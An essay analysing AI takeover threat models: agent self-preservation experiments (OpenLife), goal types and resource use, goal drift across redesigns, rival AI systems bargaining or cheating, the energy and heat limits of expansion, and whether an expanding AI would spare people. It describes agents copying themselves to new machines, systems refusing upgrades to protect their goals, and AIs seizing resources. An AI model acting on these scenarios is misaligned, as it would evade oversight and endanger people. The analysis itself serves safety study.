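*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests, reports the bliss state in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.1 and in none for the models tested from the 4.5 generation onwards. The conversations of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 usually shrank to exchanges of single emojis. In 55% of its conversations, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in a loop discussing why it couldn't stop.

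Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, still found the bliss state in four of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results. The summary doesn't list Sonnet 4.5 among the models Anthropic compared, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed out of the state in both studies.

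None of these conversations ended in a plan to acquire anything. But the models could only produce text, and behavior that changes this much between versions is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

### Agents told to stay alive

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a reason to continue. Each started with $600 and would "die" when it had spent the money on running its own model. The agents' software originally included a clause against pursuing self-preservation, replication or power. The researchers replaced it with a description of the agents as artificial life. The agents then initiated far more activity of their own, though other changes to the system may have contributed.

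No agent earned enough to survive, so after some weeks the researchers began paying each one $15 a day. The group's first independent income in the twelve weeks was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The agents also worked together to design a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer once the others agreed that its old computer had failed. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to seize resources or escape, but people were metering the agents' spending and could stop them at any time.

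Companies have more ordinary reasons to build systems that act without instructions. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that starts choosing its own tasks when its user has been away for 30 minutes. Its policy allows inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, but forbids payments and publication. The assistant would not stop just because the user never came back.

An AI system that went idle would eventually fail because nothing would maintain it, so the systems still running years later would be those with a standing purpose that kept their equipment working. AI systems running an economy would need such purposes while people were still alive, since nobody could run thousands of mines and factories by typing a request for every repair. A chat model's idleness is therefore weak evidence about what a system that already manages a national grid would do.

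### Goals that end and goals that don't

A standing purpose need not lead to expansion. Whether it does depends on how much the system gains from having more:

| Type of goal | Example | Use for more resources |
|---|---|---|
| A task with an end | Make 32 paperclips | None, once the system is sure it has finished |
| Upkeep | Keep this data centre running | Spare parts, backups and defences |
| Diminishing returns | Each doubling of knowledge is worth as much as the last | Always some, but less and less for each extra unit |
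| Open-ended | Make as many paperclips as possible | Always as much as before |

Even a task with an end can go on consuming resources, as in Bostrom's case of the agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Suppose more checking would raise the chance of success by Δp, success is worth V, and the checking costs c. The system has a reason to continue while

Δp × V > c

Suppose an AI has the goal of making a fixed number of paperclips and assigns a value V to reaching that number. If it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to having miscounted, checking can gain it at most a millionth of V. It will stop checking if its goal subtracts a hundred-thousandth of V for another day of computing. If its goal subtracts nothing, even the smallest gain justifies another check. A limit on the number of paperclips therefore protects people less than a penalty on the effort of making them.

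Upkeep goals are harder to classify. A system whose only goal was to keep one data centre running could use few resources for centuries, or it could try to eliminate every rival on the planet to keep the data centre safe. Real systems may also have many goals at once. A single open-ended goal could drive expansion, unless other goals, such as a strong preference for leaving forests alone, weighed against it.

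### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known illustration of an open-ended goal comes from a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It harms people without any hostility toward them, because it can use the material in their bodies and the land they occupy.

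The paperclip example shows that three assumptions are enough for disaster: a goal for which more is always better, no competing concern for people, and the power to act on the goal. But Bostrom stipulates all three, so the example can't show how likely they are. Nobody trains an AI system on paperclips alone, and training on human writing and many kinds of task seems more likely to produce a muddle of habits and preferences than one quantity to maximise. People also often tell the story as a warning about careless instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply to that version, which is that a system that misread requests so badly would fail at small jobs first. Yudkowsky's version avoids this objection by supposing that training accidentally produces a system that wants some arrangement of matter as pointless to people as tiny paperclips, and that system could understand its instructions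 perfectly without caring about them.

### Whether the goals would last

Copying software is far more reliable than copying genes. A system can compare a copy of its weights with the original, find a single changed digit and correct it. Exact copies can still come to behave differently, because each builds up its own memories.

Redesign is riskier because a system that builds a more capable successor has to give it the same goals, and human developers can't yet reliably give their systems the goals they intend. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the goals, they would survive 100 redesigns only 37% of the time (0.99^100). A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per redesign. Most goals give a system reason to protect them, and it could test successors, keep old versions to judge new ones, or refuse to upgrade. These methods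 all assume the system can tell what its own goals are.

Selection could also change the population. Suppose nearly all copies double every 18 months, but one in a million has drifted towards faster growth and doubles every year. The fast growers would take about 60 years to match the rest in number. But growth on Earth would end after roughly 19 years, when the majority reached the planet's energy limit, and the fast growers would by then be about 77 in a million. Drift would matter more in a long expansion through space, or if the fast growers took the others' resources.

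### Several systems at once

Several AI systems might remain, since different companies and countries train different models, and each might end up controlling some power stations and factories. If they became rivals, a system that stopped after making 32 paperclips could lose its land to one that never stopped, so even a system with a limited goal would have reason to build weapons and secure supplies.

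War would hurt both sides, since power grids and chip factories are easy to damage and slow to replace. Two systems that could estimate their chances of winning might prefer to divide the territory. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems go further and agree on a joint successor. A bargain like that needs some way to check promises. Models cheated their suppliers in Andon Labs' vending simulation, which suggests that AI systems won't always be honest with one another. The OpenLife agents did try to build trust by signing records of one another's memories.

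Influence between models can also be lopsided. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model drifted towards its own style when it debated a copy of itself. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku tended to pull its partners towards its habits, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The debates concerned style and opinion rather than territory, but a mixed population of AI systems might likewise not end up with the average of its members' aims.

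### From 20 terawatts to the planet's limits

If an open-ended goal did win out, energy would set the first hard limit. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(120,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 12.6

At one doubling every 1.2 to 1.5 years, this would take 15 to 19 years.

Solar panels on land couldn't get that far. A good panel in a sunny place yields about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Even if every panel did that well, covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today. Going further would take panels at sea or in orbit, or nuclear power.

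Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Ground-based solar power adds relatively little, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Nuclear power and sunlight beamed down from orbit add new heat. Each extra watt per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, eventually warms the surface by very roughly 0.8°C:

| Doublings from today | Power | New heat per square metre | Rough eventual warming |
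|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.03°C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 1.3 W | 1°C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 5 W | 4°C |
| 10 | 20,480 TW | 40 W | Too large for this rule |

At ten doublings, runaway heating may begin. Physicists calculate that a planet with a steamy atmosphere can radiate only about 280 to 310 watts per square metre into space, and Earth already absorbs about 240 from the Sun. If the total heat rose much beyond that limit, the surface would keep heating until the oceans evaporated.

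In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scenario in which power plants and computers multiply until their heat makes the planet unliveable and boils the oceans, and the system goes on to capture the Sun's output and send probes to other stars. Heating and evaporating all the seawater would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, or nearly 1,000 years of the full 120,000 terawatts, and people and crops would die of heat long before it was finished.

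An AI system with no people to protect might still keep the planet cool enough for its chips, and move the work that produces the most heat into orbit. Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population would colonise space before it reached hard physical limits. If that were impossible, she expects it would grow until it reached what she calls Earth's carrying capacity for AI "life".

### Taking Mercury apart

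Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford University, worked out how such an expansion might go in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). Machines land on Mercury, mine it and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors power more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. They calculated that this cycle could take the planet apart in about 31 years. The resulting swarm would capture much of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is today's energy use doubled about 44 times. Around six hours of that output could launch probes towards every galaxy they could still reach.

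Armstrong and Sandberg studied how easily any advanced civilisation could spread, and why, if spreading is so easy, astronomers see no sign that one has. They were not writing about a hostile AI. Their calculation assumes machines that can copy themselves completely from raw rock, something nobody has achieved on Earth. It shows that energy and matter would not prevent the expansion, but not that anyone could build the machines.

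### Whether it would spare people

If people were still alive when an AI system no longer needed them, it could leave them alone and give up very little in the long run. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a system with a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them.

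Training gives some reason to expect that an AI would care slightly about people. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks, the model's choices ranked 87% of harmful tasks below doing nothing. A system might also be cautious about harming people because it couldn't rule out that it was being tested, or that it would one day meet a more powerful civilisation that cared how it had treated its makers.

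Yudkowsky responded in a 2024 essay to the argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77, which he would not send to every stranger who asked merely because he could afford it. Likewise, an AI would give up the resources only if it wanted humanity to survive.

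Even a system with some concern for people might prefer to change them, much as humans liked wolves enough to keep them but bred them into dogs. People might also build a rival AI, which would make them a serious danger to the system even if they used little of the available sunlight.

Sparing people would require a much larger sacrifice at the start, while the system is confined to Earth, because they need the same land, water and cool air as its industry. If it ran on nuclear power and limited extra warming to 1°C for their sake, it could use only about 640 terawatts, half a per cent of the 120,000. It could avoid most of that sacrifice by keeping a few thousand people in a cooled shelter, but that would preserve the species and not the billions alive today. Or it could wait until its industry had moved into space. A patient system would lose little by waiting, for the same reason that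 the AI system in *AI 2027* had little to lose by delaying its takeover, but a system in a race with rivals might not think it had time.
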